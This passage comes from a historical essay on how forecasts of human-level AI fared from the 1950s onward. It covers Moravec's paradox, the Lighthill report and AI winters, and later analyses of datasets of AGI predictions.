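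A skill's age can't be the whole explanation. Erdil points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers pass information to one another much faster than people do. He adds the condition that natural selection must have strongly rewarded improvement throughout that time, as it did with sight. An animal gains little from communicating well if others of its species communicate badly.

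The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay of January 2026. He says that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a sample of all tasks, including the many that researchers find too dull or too hopeless to discuss. He sorts tasks into four groups, with examples such as these:

| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
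| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses; judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers mostly talk about tasks like football and web search, which differ in difficulty for people and computers. Anyone who ignores the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both will naturally find that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for computers.

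This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law or using it to predict what machines will do next. It is a weaker objection to the historical claim, which is only that a task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. The optimists had also named chess, theorems and language before anyone knew which would come first, so nobody chose those examples afterwards to fit the paradox.

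Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks, but they worked only in narrow settings where somebody had specified all the rules. Reasoning about the everyday world takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox also consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could have without the older ones. If so, the optimists of 1957 had made even less progress on reasoning than Moravec thought.

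He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, but they needed graphics chips to make them practical. The need for these chips supports an argument Moravec made before his paradox had a name.

### Whether the computers were powerful enough

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that human vision performs about 1.6 million times as many simple image operations per second as a PDP-10, a computer many AI laboratories used. He blamed the field's disappointing progress on a shortage of computing power on this scale. He compared researchers to people trying to fly without a strong enough engine, and wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly.

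The later essay *Ripples and Puddles* describes the neglect of computing power as a mistake on both sides. Many critics saw how fast computers did routine work and concluded that the machines were enormously powerful, so they must lack some special human principle. Some AI researchers also thought the hardware was sufficient and that only difficult conceptual problems held them up.

McCarthy came close to that view in his reply to Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision, but he doubted that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false". By Moravec's own figures,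 a newer computer should be able to process a picture fully in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so anyone with such a solution for vision could demonstrate it.

McCarthy won that point, since nobody could. But his belief that the computers of 1976 were already good enough now looks wrong, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power. Only some of the pessimists made the mistake Moravec described. Lucas's argument from Gödel would have applied to a computer of any speed. Those who laughed at the size of a brain made of vacuum tubes had noticed the shortage of power but wrongly thought it permanent.

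### One threshold or many dimensions

When Jefferson discussed whether "machine equals brain", he treated intelligence as a threshold that a machine either has or hasn't crossed. Simon did the same when he announced in 1957 that thinking machines already existed. Good instead used a single scale, running from a lizard through an ordinary baby to a baby Newton.

Around 1960, Armer proposed instead that intelligent behaviour is a continuum with many dimensions, and that only research could show how far machines would move along it. He compared a jet, a jeep and a man as means of travel. A jet is much the fastest between two airports, a jeep can cross a field where no jet could land, and a man can climb a ladder. Which of them travels best depends on the journey, and in Armer's view, whether a machine is more intelligent than a person likewise depends on the task.

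In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. Even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the computer's abilities vary too much for a single score to describe them.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) also did not think it safe to say exactly at what level the brain is superior to a machine. He expected such a level to exist for a long time, but thought it might keep moving upwards.

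Some questions do require a threshold, however. Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether a machine can design better machines than people can, and hardly at all on its skill at poetry. Simon's more general forecast was also better than his announcement, because it described the range of problems machines could handle growing until it matched the human range. The error was to treat performance at one task as a measure of everything else. Optimists did this when they expected a chess champion to be a good executive, and so did the man in Armer's list who would not believe in thinking machines until one had proved Fermat's last theorem.

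### The machines of the day and the progress of the day

Turing suspected that people who said a machine would never do something were generalizing from the few machines they had seen. Wiener found the same habit ten years later among the public, who still thought of machines much as Samuel Butler's Victorian readers had. People told him that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, an attitude he thought "should be rejected in its entirety". Draughts programs that learned could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and people who had played against these programs reported that they showed originality.

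Muehlhauser read a chapter of Taube's 1961 book as arguing that machine learning is impossible, though he admits that he could not follow the chapter's logic. But Taube then conceded that some programs had already learned to play games.

Optimists made the corresponding mistake about the speed of research. Grabiner (1986) observed in *Computers and the Nature of Man* that some AI workers who had written a program that played chess or solved a class of puzzles also said they were on the way to simulating thought. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of the earliest researchers regarded their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that they would overcome in a matter of years.

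Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only effort and money from goals that need an idea nobody has had yet. The time needed for the first kind can often be predicted fairly well. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since the nineteenth century, with no sensible way of saying when they will succeed. Simon and Newell wrote as though the remaining work was mostly of the first kind, when it needed several ideas that did not yet exist.

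A forecast can also be too cautious because nobody foresees the new ideas that will come. Shannon warned against this mistake in 1963. He wrote that forecasters start from past trends and can't foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and miss the aeroplane.

Both camps treated something temporary as fixed, but I would not blame them equally for their mistakes.

Computers were plainly getting bigger and faster every year, so there was little excuse for judging all future machines by those of 1950, though the future supply of good ideas was much harder to estimate. Lucas and others who argued from principle did not make this mistake, because their arguments did not depend on the state of the machines.

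### Certainty

Taube's answer was "never", and in 1967 Minsky was "convinced" that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither had evidence to justify such confidence. Overconfidence was probably the error that the most prominent people in both camps shared most fully, but cautious people published less, so the surviving texts may make both camps look more confident than they were.

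Armstrong and colleagues draw on research showing that how well experts judge depends mainly on the kind of task. Experts do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A forecast of AGI concerns something that has never happened, and the forecaster may wait decades for the result. A pessimist is even worse placed, because a forecast of "never" has no date on which it can be checked. Skill in logic or neurosurgery was therefore little help to anyone making these predictions.

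A few people gave ranges. Good multiplied and divided his guess by one and a half to get his range, and Licklider allowed anything from 10 to 500 years. Wiener reported that friends of his who worked on chess programs expected one to play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He added that he was not a chess expert and would not make a prediction himself. Belle became the first machine to earn a master's rating in 1983, just within his friends' range.

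Forecasters who gave a range did not always do better. Good's 1959 range for a useful artificial brain ended in 1989, which was still too early, and Licklider's range was so wide that it could hardly be wrong.

### Standards that moved

Minsky remarked that people call an act intelligent only until they understand how it is done, a habit writers now call the AI effect. Anyone who applies this standard can never call a machine intelligent once they understand how it works, and people who build machines usually know a good deal about how their machines work.

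ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, shows why the habit is not always unreasonable. It played a psychotherapist. In an exchange that Grabiner reproduces, a patient typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and later that her father was afraid of everybody. Asked what else came to mind about her father, she typed "Bullies", and the program asked whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program worked by looking for certain words, answering "mother" with a request to hear more about the family and "always" with a request for an example. If it found none, it went back to something the patient had earlier introduced with "my", which is how it produced the seemingly perceptive question about her boyfriend.

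Some people suggested that ELIZA had passed the Turing test, and others that such programs could provide cheap therapy on a large scale. Weizenbaum, who knew how simple the program was, was shocked. It was fair to think less of ELIZA after learning its method, because the method showed that the program had no information about fathers or boyfriends, which helped people predict how it would do in other conversations. Similarly, the way Deep Blue won at chess showed how little else it could do. People change the standard unfairly when they reject a performance merely because some mechanism produced it, as Turing complained that his listeners did.

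Pessimists more often raised the standard for machine thinking or chose one that nobody could check, such as Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Optimists tended to lower the standard. Simon used "create" for finding short proofs in elementary logic, and his prediction about psychology described the qualifying theories so loosely that almost any might count. Vague standards protected claims on both sides from refutation. Levy and the researchers who bet against him avoided this problem by agreeing beforehand on a chess match and a date.

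### Answering the worst statements

Armer blamed exaggerated claims for driving scientists to the opposite extreme. Computer builders embarrassed by talk of "giant brains" had replied that their machines only did arithmetic, which was also an overstatement.

According to Grabiner, Dreyfus was answering the predictions of enthusiasts in the 1960s, and the debate confused the philosophical question of what machines could ever do with the factual question of what existing programs had done. AI researchers then replied to Dreyfus as if he had tried to prove machine intelligence impossible. One reply compared him to the seventeenth-century philosophers who denied that a vacuum could exist. His rhetoric invited this reading, but he had conceded in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle reproduce the brain's behaviour.

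Papert seems to have regretted the quality of the argument, though he contributed to it. He wrote that he would have liked to write instead about the difficulty everyone has in fitting people and machines into one system of thought, but felt a more direct duty to discuss Dreyfus's papers as they stood.

Both camps had this fault, though not everyone in them did. Turing took Jefferson's lecture seriously despite its jokes about valves, and Lucas printed and answered objections from Putnam and Rogers. It is also a fault of argument, which does not by itself make a forecast wrong. Its main effect was that moderates such as Shannon and Bar-Hillel received less attention than they deserved.

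### What people could have known

These errors are easier to see now. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. Whichever ending he gave them, they thought it more likely than people who had read the same account without an ending did. This tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable is called hindsight bias. Armstrong and colleagues add that people misremember their own past predictions as more accurate than they were, which is a good reason to rely on what forecasters wrote at the time.

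The Dartmouth proposal turned out to be badly wrong, but it would have looked reasonable to a reader in 1955. Its four proposers had a record of building simple models of complicated problems and getting useful results, and the new problems looked similar to the old ones. They divided the work sensibly, and they knew that exhaustive search is inefficient and that a machine might have to cope with unreliable parts. Logic and information theory had recently made great progress, and more seemed likely.

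A careful reader could still have doubted the proposal. Philosophers had been describing the complexity of the mind for centuries, and the first successes with formal models might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 also had a tiny memory compared with the brain, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thought. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right in 1955, and conclude that the proposal mainly needed more humility about which parts would prove hard.

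This is a fair defence of the Dartmouth group, but it covers only what they wrote in 1955. By 1967, when Minsky made his boldest forecast, Bar-Hillel had explained why machine translation had stalled, the ALPAC committee had confirmed it, and Dreyfus had described the same pattern in other areas. People had also identified several of the shared errors at the time. Armer and Wiener wrote about thresholds around 1960, and Shannon warned in 1963 about extending trends. Underestimating the difficulty of sight is the easiest mistake to forgive, because that difficulty was less obvious until researchers connected cameras to their computers.

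Hindsight can also make the critics seem more convincing than they would have at the time. Muehlhauser guessed that Dreyfus's paper would have persuaded him in 1965, but he also imagined setting it aside because the experts thought little of it, or never reading it because it was a philosopher's attack on eminent computer scientists.

### Dates and impossibilities

The optimists' record also looks worse because their claims were easier to refute. Simon said that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and by November 1967 he was clearly wrong. The claim that no machine will ever think has no deadline. It can become less plausible as machines do more of what people do, but a pessimist can always say that something essential is still missing, and if that is consciousness, even AGI would not settle the matter.

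A claim that something is impossible can still be a prediction. The law of conservation of energy implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail, and one that worked would refute it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for testable predictions in such claims. Lucas set no limit on what machines could do in practice, so the strongest prediction they could extract from his argument was that advanced AI systems would have trouble with statements about themselves, which is much weaker than his own claim.

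The missed dates were strong evidence that thinking machines would not come soon, but only weak evidence for the pessimists who thought they would never come. Suppose somebody in 1957 saw a 50% chance that a thinking machine would never come and a 50% chance that one would come within the next 200 years, with every decade equally likely. Twenty years without one should have raised their estimate for "never" to only about 53%.

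### Errors of one camp alone

The two camps did not share every error. Only pessimists treated the lack of a known method as proof that none could exist, or tried to settle the question with a definition of "machine". Those who relied on Gödel's theorem also assumed that people escape a limit shown only for formal systems.

The first-step fallacy, by contrast, was the optimists' error. They had less excuse for it than the Dartmouth group had for its plan, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves reported that the time their program needed rose steeply with each further step in a proof. The optimists were also predicting how long their own work would take. Armstrong and colleagues note that managers often estimate the length of a project quite well, as long as they are not directly involved in it.

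## How the failed forecasts changed what researchers would predict

*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that by the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded AI research, feared that AI researchers were not delivering the results they had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, were also asking for expensive American computers. Brian Flowers, who headed the council, wanted a general view of AI from an outsider, and chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow.

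### What Lighthill concluded

Lighthill spent two months reading about AI and questioning people who worked on it or in related fields, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey the next year with four replies, all of which appear in *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). He divided the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation: machines for specific jobs, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
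- B, building robots: devices and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. By this definition a chess program is a robot.
- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system: models that help explain how brains work and how people think.

B also stood for "bridge". Lighthill reasoned that A belonged with engineering and C with biology and psychology, so only successful work in B could justify treating AI as a single field. He found progress in A and C respectable but disappointing, and progress in B much worse.

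Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion above all, because it defeated general programs that had to use a large store of facts. Programs succeeded when people built in detailed knowledge of one kind of problem. DENDRAL, for example, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Lighthill gave most of the credit for such successes to the people who supplied the knowledge. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and he attributed even that mainly to the human skill that went into their formulas for judging positions. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

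Lighthill also used the optimists' forecasts against them. He wrote that publicised predictions had gone beyond what most people in the field expected, and that their failure had embarrassed those people. Researchers he called able and respected were still suggesting in letters to him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before relying on these.

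Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. It would have been remarkable, he wrote, if a handful of scientists had matched an intelligence that took a million years to evolve in only 25 years of work. Lighthill was right that a missed date is a reason to doubt the next date from the same people, but it is poor evidence about whether a program for analysing sentences is good science, which the council also had to decide.

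Lighthill's own forecast was cautious. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000, and expected the field of AI to break up over the next 25 years as each part moved closer to the subject it served. He was largely right, since by the 1990s many researchers in vision, speech and robotics worked in separate communities with their own conferences. He was too pessimistic about computers reading handwriting, which he said appeared "completely out of reach". American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s. He did not argue in the report that machines could never think, so he belongs among the critics of method.

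### The televised debate and McCarthy's reply

The BBC then televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London, which AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) dates to June 1973. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, begins with predictions that robots would compete with people, and even outstrip them, by 2000. It describes Lighthill as very pessimistic that even the largest computers could give robots anything like human intelligence. His opponents were Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had left Edinburgh's AI department for Bristol.

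McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), show what he planned to argue, though not what he said on the night. A Soviet colleague had called chess the fruit fly of AI. Geneticists use fruit flies because they are convenient, and McCarthy wanted to ask whether Lighthill would advocate "doing genetics on elephants". He noted that making machines as intelligent as people "may take a long time" and asked why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years. The notes contain no forecast of when it would succeed.

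In his written reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether or not animals did it the same way. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it.

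McCarthy then partly agreed that the field had deserved the attack. He wrote that too many researchers made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining what they had learned. Others, he wrote, had invented a general scheme of intelligent behaviour, believed that it would cover any problem, and published predictions of what computers would achieve by certain times. His examples included the General Problem Solver. He wrote that it would be "a great relief to the rest of the workers in AI" if such inventors expressed their hopes more guardedly. He also declined to set a date for master-level chess, although he had bet Levy £250 that a program would be able to beat Levy by 1978.

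### How far the forecasts explain the cuts

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. The historical introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade. Britain had only two main centres of AI research to begin with, so the often repeated statement that the government ended support at all but two universities makes the cuts sound more dramatic than they were.

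Forecasts were only one of the causes. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer", so his survey was less independent than it looked. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Given that belief, Lighthill was unlikely to admire category B, whatever its researchers had predicted. Edinburgh's AI researchers were also quarrelling over administration and computer time. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found in 1982 that the publicity, the concentration of talent and the light teaching duties in AI had made other departments hostile.

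The field's defenders did not make a strong case for more money either. Sutherland admitted that Britain was doing little first-class basic research and that much of its work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum at once. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's department, mostly agreed with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, also agreed, but ten years later he co-wrote a report to the council's successor that recommended strengthening Edinburgh. AI then received new money through the Alvey Programme, a national effort in computing.

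In the United States, the main laboratories depended on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which had given them large grants with few conditions. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. Congress soon softened the wording, but the agency kept pressing for military uses, especially under George Heilmeier, its director from 1975. Missed forecasts of thinking machines cannot explain the amendment, because it came out of Vietnam War arguments over the military's role in universities and covered every science.

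Broken promises matter more in speech recognition. From 1971 ARPA spent about $15 million over five years on programs to understand spoken sentences. By 1976 Carnegie Mellon's program, Harpy, could handle about 1,000 words. This formally met the target, but the sentences had to follow a restricted grammar, and ARPA did not fund the follow-up that researchers wanted. Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that many researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Having promised the agency too much, they felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. However, these promises were about what particular systems would do within a few years, and ARPA's disappointment did not depend on anyone's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

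The long-range forecasts therefore seem to have done more damage in Britain, where Lighthill discussed them openly, than in America. Even in Britain, nobody can say how the council would have decided without them.

### The retreat from dates

In the 1970s McCarthy said that human-level AI might take five to 500 years. No one alive at the time could have shown him to be wrong, because the range extended into the twenty-fifth century. But he was still giving an opinion, since a range that wide makes sense if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

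Most of McCarthy's colleagues stopped giving even ranges. The published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined include only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. He thinks few experts in those years discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. Moravec was one exception, writing in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. The collection is surely incomplete, and people may have talked more freely than they wrote, as the scientists who sent letters to Lighthill did.

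Researchers instead made promises about narrower tasks. Expert systems, the main products of the period, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, decided which rules to apply. Stanford's MYCIN, for example, advised doctors on serious infections. In a test published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. A hospital or funder could check a result like this within a few years, though it was no evidence of when a machine would understand a newspaper.

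Researchers who took the new approach accepted one of Lighthill's findings, that programs worked when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject. Their systems also sold well. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Firms used expert systems for tasks such as configuring computers and looking for mineral deposits.

Ambitious deadlines returned when funding did, this time in project plans. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which planners hoped would reason and converse. DARPA followed in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving vehicle. By then, researchers who had kept quiet about AGI for ten years had new expectations to worry about.

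### The 1984 panel and the "AI winter"

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on these worries at its 1984 conference, and its magazine printed the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's vehicles fail to move, Japan's project comes to nothing, every new AI company fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything called AI. He said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter". His wording shows that people were already using the term, although the panel is usually credited with introducing it. The term echoes "nuclear winter", then a new phrase for the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war.

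McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He said the unease was strongest among people who had been in AI for more than about four years, who could remember the field before the boom. The panel's warning depended more on this experience than on any particular forecast from the 1960s.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, cited his own failed forecast. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty might not be enough. He also recalled that when he entered the field in the 1960s and described his work to people, they asked whether computers couldn't do that already. Evidently the public could overestimate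 what computers did without much encouragement from Simon or Minsky.

Schank worried more about large companies than about the press. Many were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and he expected their presidents to complain to the Defense Department when the groups produced too little. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer and thought the officials in charge knew what they were doing.

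McDermott's unlikely scenario proved fairly accurate. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its AI spending, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing machines that could converse. Expert systems had proved expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow subjects. Cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software as the specialised machines, so some AI companies would have failed even if nobody had exaggerated.

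### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Later writers also applied the term "AI winter" to the 1970s, although nobody used it at the time. Senator dates a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Historians disagree about whether that period deserves the name. Crevier's 1993 history describes lost grants and disappointed researchers, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard AI textbook, call the years from 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality". Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of the field, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom. In 2023 the historian Thomas Haigh rejected the label in "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", pointing out, among other things, that membership of SIGART, the professional group for AI, grew strongly during the 1970s.

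These accounts conflict less than their labels suggest. Russell and Norvig's "dose of reality" period ends before Nilsson's boom begins, and their textbook dates work on knowledge-based systems to as early as 1969. Britain lost most of its support for basic research while American laboratories were developing expert systems, so researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford could have given opposite but accurate reports of 1975.

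The remaining disagreement is about what to measure. AI was growing in membership and applications, but confidence in AGI was much lower than in 1967. That loss of confidence matters more to the history of forecasts, and it continued after funding returned in the 1980s. "Winter" is a misleading name for the state of the whole field in the 1970s, though it would be reasonable for public forecasting of AGI.

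### How the optimists became a warning

The widely repeated short history of early AI relies on three shortened, misdated or doubtful quotations. In that version, the Dartmouth group thought it could solve AI in one summer, Simon promised machines that could do any human job by 1985, Minsky promised human-level intelligence in three to eight years, and then the money ran out. The Dartmouth proposers actually expected progress on parts of the problem, and Minsky denied making the statement that *Life* attributed to him. Simon made his twenty-year forecast in a 1960 essay, but writers who cite the 1965 book in which he reprinted it give his deadline as 1985 instead of 1980.

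Writers who copy forecasts from one another tend to drop the conditions attached to them, because a number and a date are easier to remember. This makes the optimists look more foolish than they were, though they were optimistic. It also makes the funding cuts look like a simple punishment for bad forecasts, when the Vietnam War, the quarrels at Edinburgh and the price of American computers also contributed.

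In a 1996 study of the perceptron, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that Minsky and Papert's proofs did not show that work on neural networks was pointless. The claim that they did became the official version, he argued, because of how the dispute ended. Researchers competing for money and reputation had helped write the history that others then used as a lesson.

Other sociologists have studied why scientists exaggerate even when they know the risks. Mads Borup and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 2006, describe expectations as a way to attract money and allies to work that has no results yet. People who have invested then judge the work by those same expectations. This fits Simon's defence that bold forecasts galvanize a field, and Moravec's account of proposals that promised more each time. A laboratory that makes a bold promise gets most of the benefit, but its failure hurts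 everyone in the field. McCarthy had asked his colleagues for restraint on behalf of "the rest of the workers in AI".

The warning is still in use. Senator concludes from the expert systems boom that researchers "should be careful about our claims", and applies this lesson to large language models. The advice is sensible for speaking to funders but less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen, because a researcher who avoids giving dates may expect thinking machines soon, expect them much later, or have no forecast at all.

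### Talking about human-level AI again

Many researchers stopped using the name AI. Longuet-Higgins had preferred "cognitive science", a term he introduced in his reply to Lighthill, and others later chose labels such as "machine intelligence" and "decision support". In 2005 the *New York Times* reported that some computer scientists had avoided the words "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming like wild-eyed dreamers. That year Nilsson urged the field to return to its original goal in an article titled "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary paid jobs that machines could do.

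Forecasts with dates also began to reappear, at first mostly outside the main AI laboratories. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. At a meeting in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy said that human-level AI was likely, but not assured, by 2056. Researchers who wanted to work on general intelligence took up the name AGI in the 2000s and began a regular series of conferences on it in 2008. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, wrote that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Neural networks made their breakthrough in recognizing objects in 2012, and short forecasts gradually became respectable again.

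## Whether the early failures count against forecasts of AGI today

Some people argue that since the 1950s experts have predicted AGI within about twenty years and have always been wrong, so the same forecast deserves less credence today. Muehlhauser, whose study set out partly to examine this view, did not say who held it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a version of the argument in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), where she described repeated cycles of confident forecasts and disappointment and traced them to mistaken assumptions about intelligence, including the first-step fallacy. In January 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that large language models were following a cycle of hype that AI had gone through many times in sixty years.

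Others reject the discount, or at least its direction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander warns that people use the poor quality of AI forecasts as an excuse to move the date whichever way they already favoured. One person says experts fall for hype, so AGI must come later than they think, while another says new technology always takes experts by surprise, so it must come sooner. If forecasts are merely unreliable, the range of plausible dates should widen at both ends.

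In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls that after a 2015 conference where many people worried about AI, he wrote an article dismissing their worries as speculation about a technology that did not exist. He had reasoned that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. By 2026 he had concluded that those institutions predict badly, and that he should listen to the people he had dismissed even when their forecasts sound wild. He now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, so he is not a neutral source.

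The argument for discounting today's forecasts depends on the claim that experts have kept placing AGI about twenty years ahead. This is untrue for part of the period. Nearly three-quarters of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll expected it to take longer, and most researchers published no dates at all for the next two decades.

### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Most of the numbers people quote in support of the claim come from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance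 if the forecaster named one.

Of the 95 forecasts, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Graphs of how far ahead experts and non-experts placed human-level AI looked almost the same, and both resembled a graph of 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a strong hint that both groups were choosing dates through similar psychological processes, and thought it likely that recent forecasts had the same faults as the failed ones.

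They also tested the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it. Of 55 forecasts by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The resemblance to failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. The fifteen failed forecasts were therefore bound to have fairly short timelines. A 1970 prediction that AI would take a century could not have been among them, however careless it was.

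The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecast was justified, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. An expert who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not.

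Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, admitted the error but kept the general conclusion that experts predict AI badly. He thought it was still supported by the wide disagreement among experts, their many failed predictions, and psychological research suggesting that nobody can develop much skill at a task that gives so little feedback. Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters into four groups, and Grace published his new figures.

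| Group | Forecasts of 10 to 25 years | Forecasts of more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the table cannot show which to believe. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen to work on it because they already expected it soon. The samples are also tiny. Grace's project AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers among the forecasters since 2000.

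### How many independent forecasts there are

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection. Grace's group removed duplicates, survey results, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing forecasts. This left 65 of the original 95. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, as the discount argument requires. But most of them were made within twenty years of one another, so they would probably be similar anyway.

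All six forecasts from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The founders of AI were unusually optimistic even among people who published forecasts, so they are a doubtful guide to later forecasters. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a forecast in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people answering a survey.

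Of the 65 forecasts whose origins Muehlhauser examined, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources supply about 70% of the collection. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, which would make 75 forecasts in all, so the figure should probably be 19.) The people who collected the forecasts also had links to some of the same futurists. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from these.

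The failures in even a large and varied collection of forecasts would also not be independent evidence. Forecasts of AGI for 1978, 1980 and 1994 all failed because nobody had built it by 1994, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. A more direct question is how much that single long absence of AGI should lower anyone's expectations.

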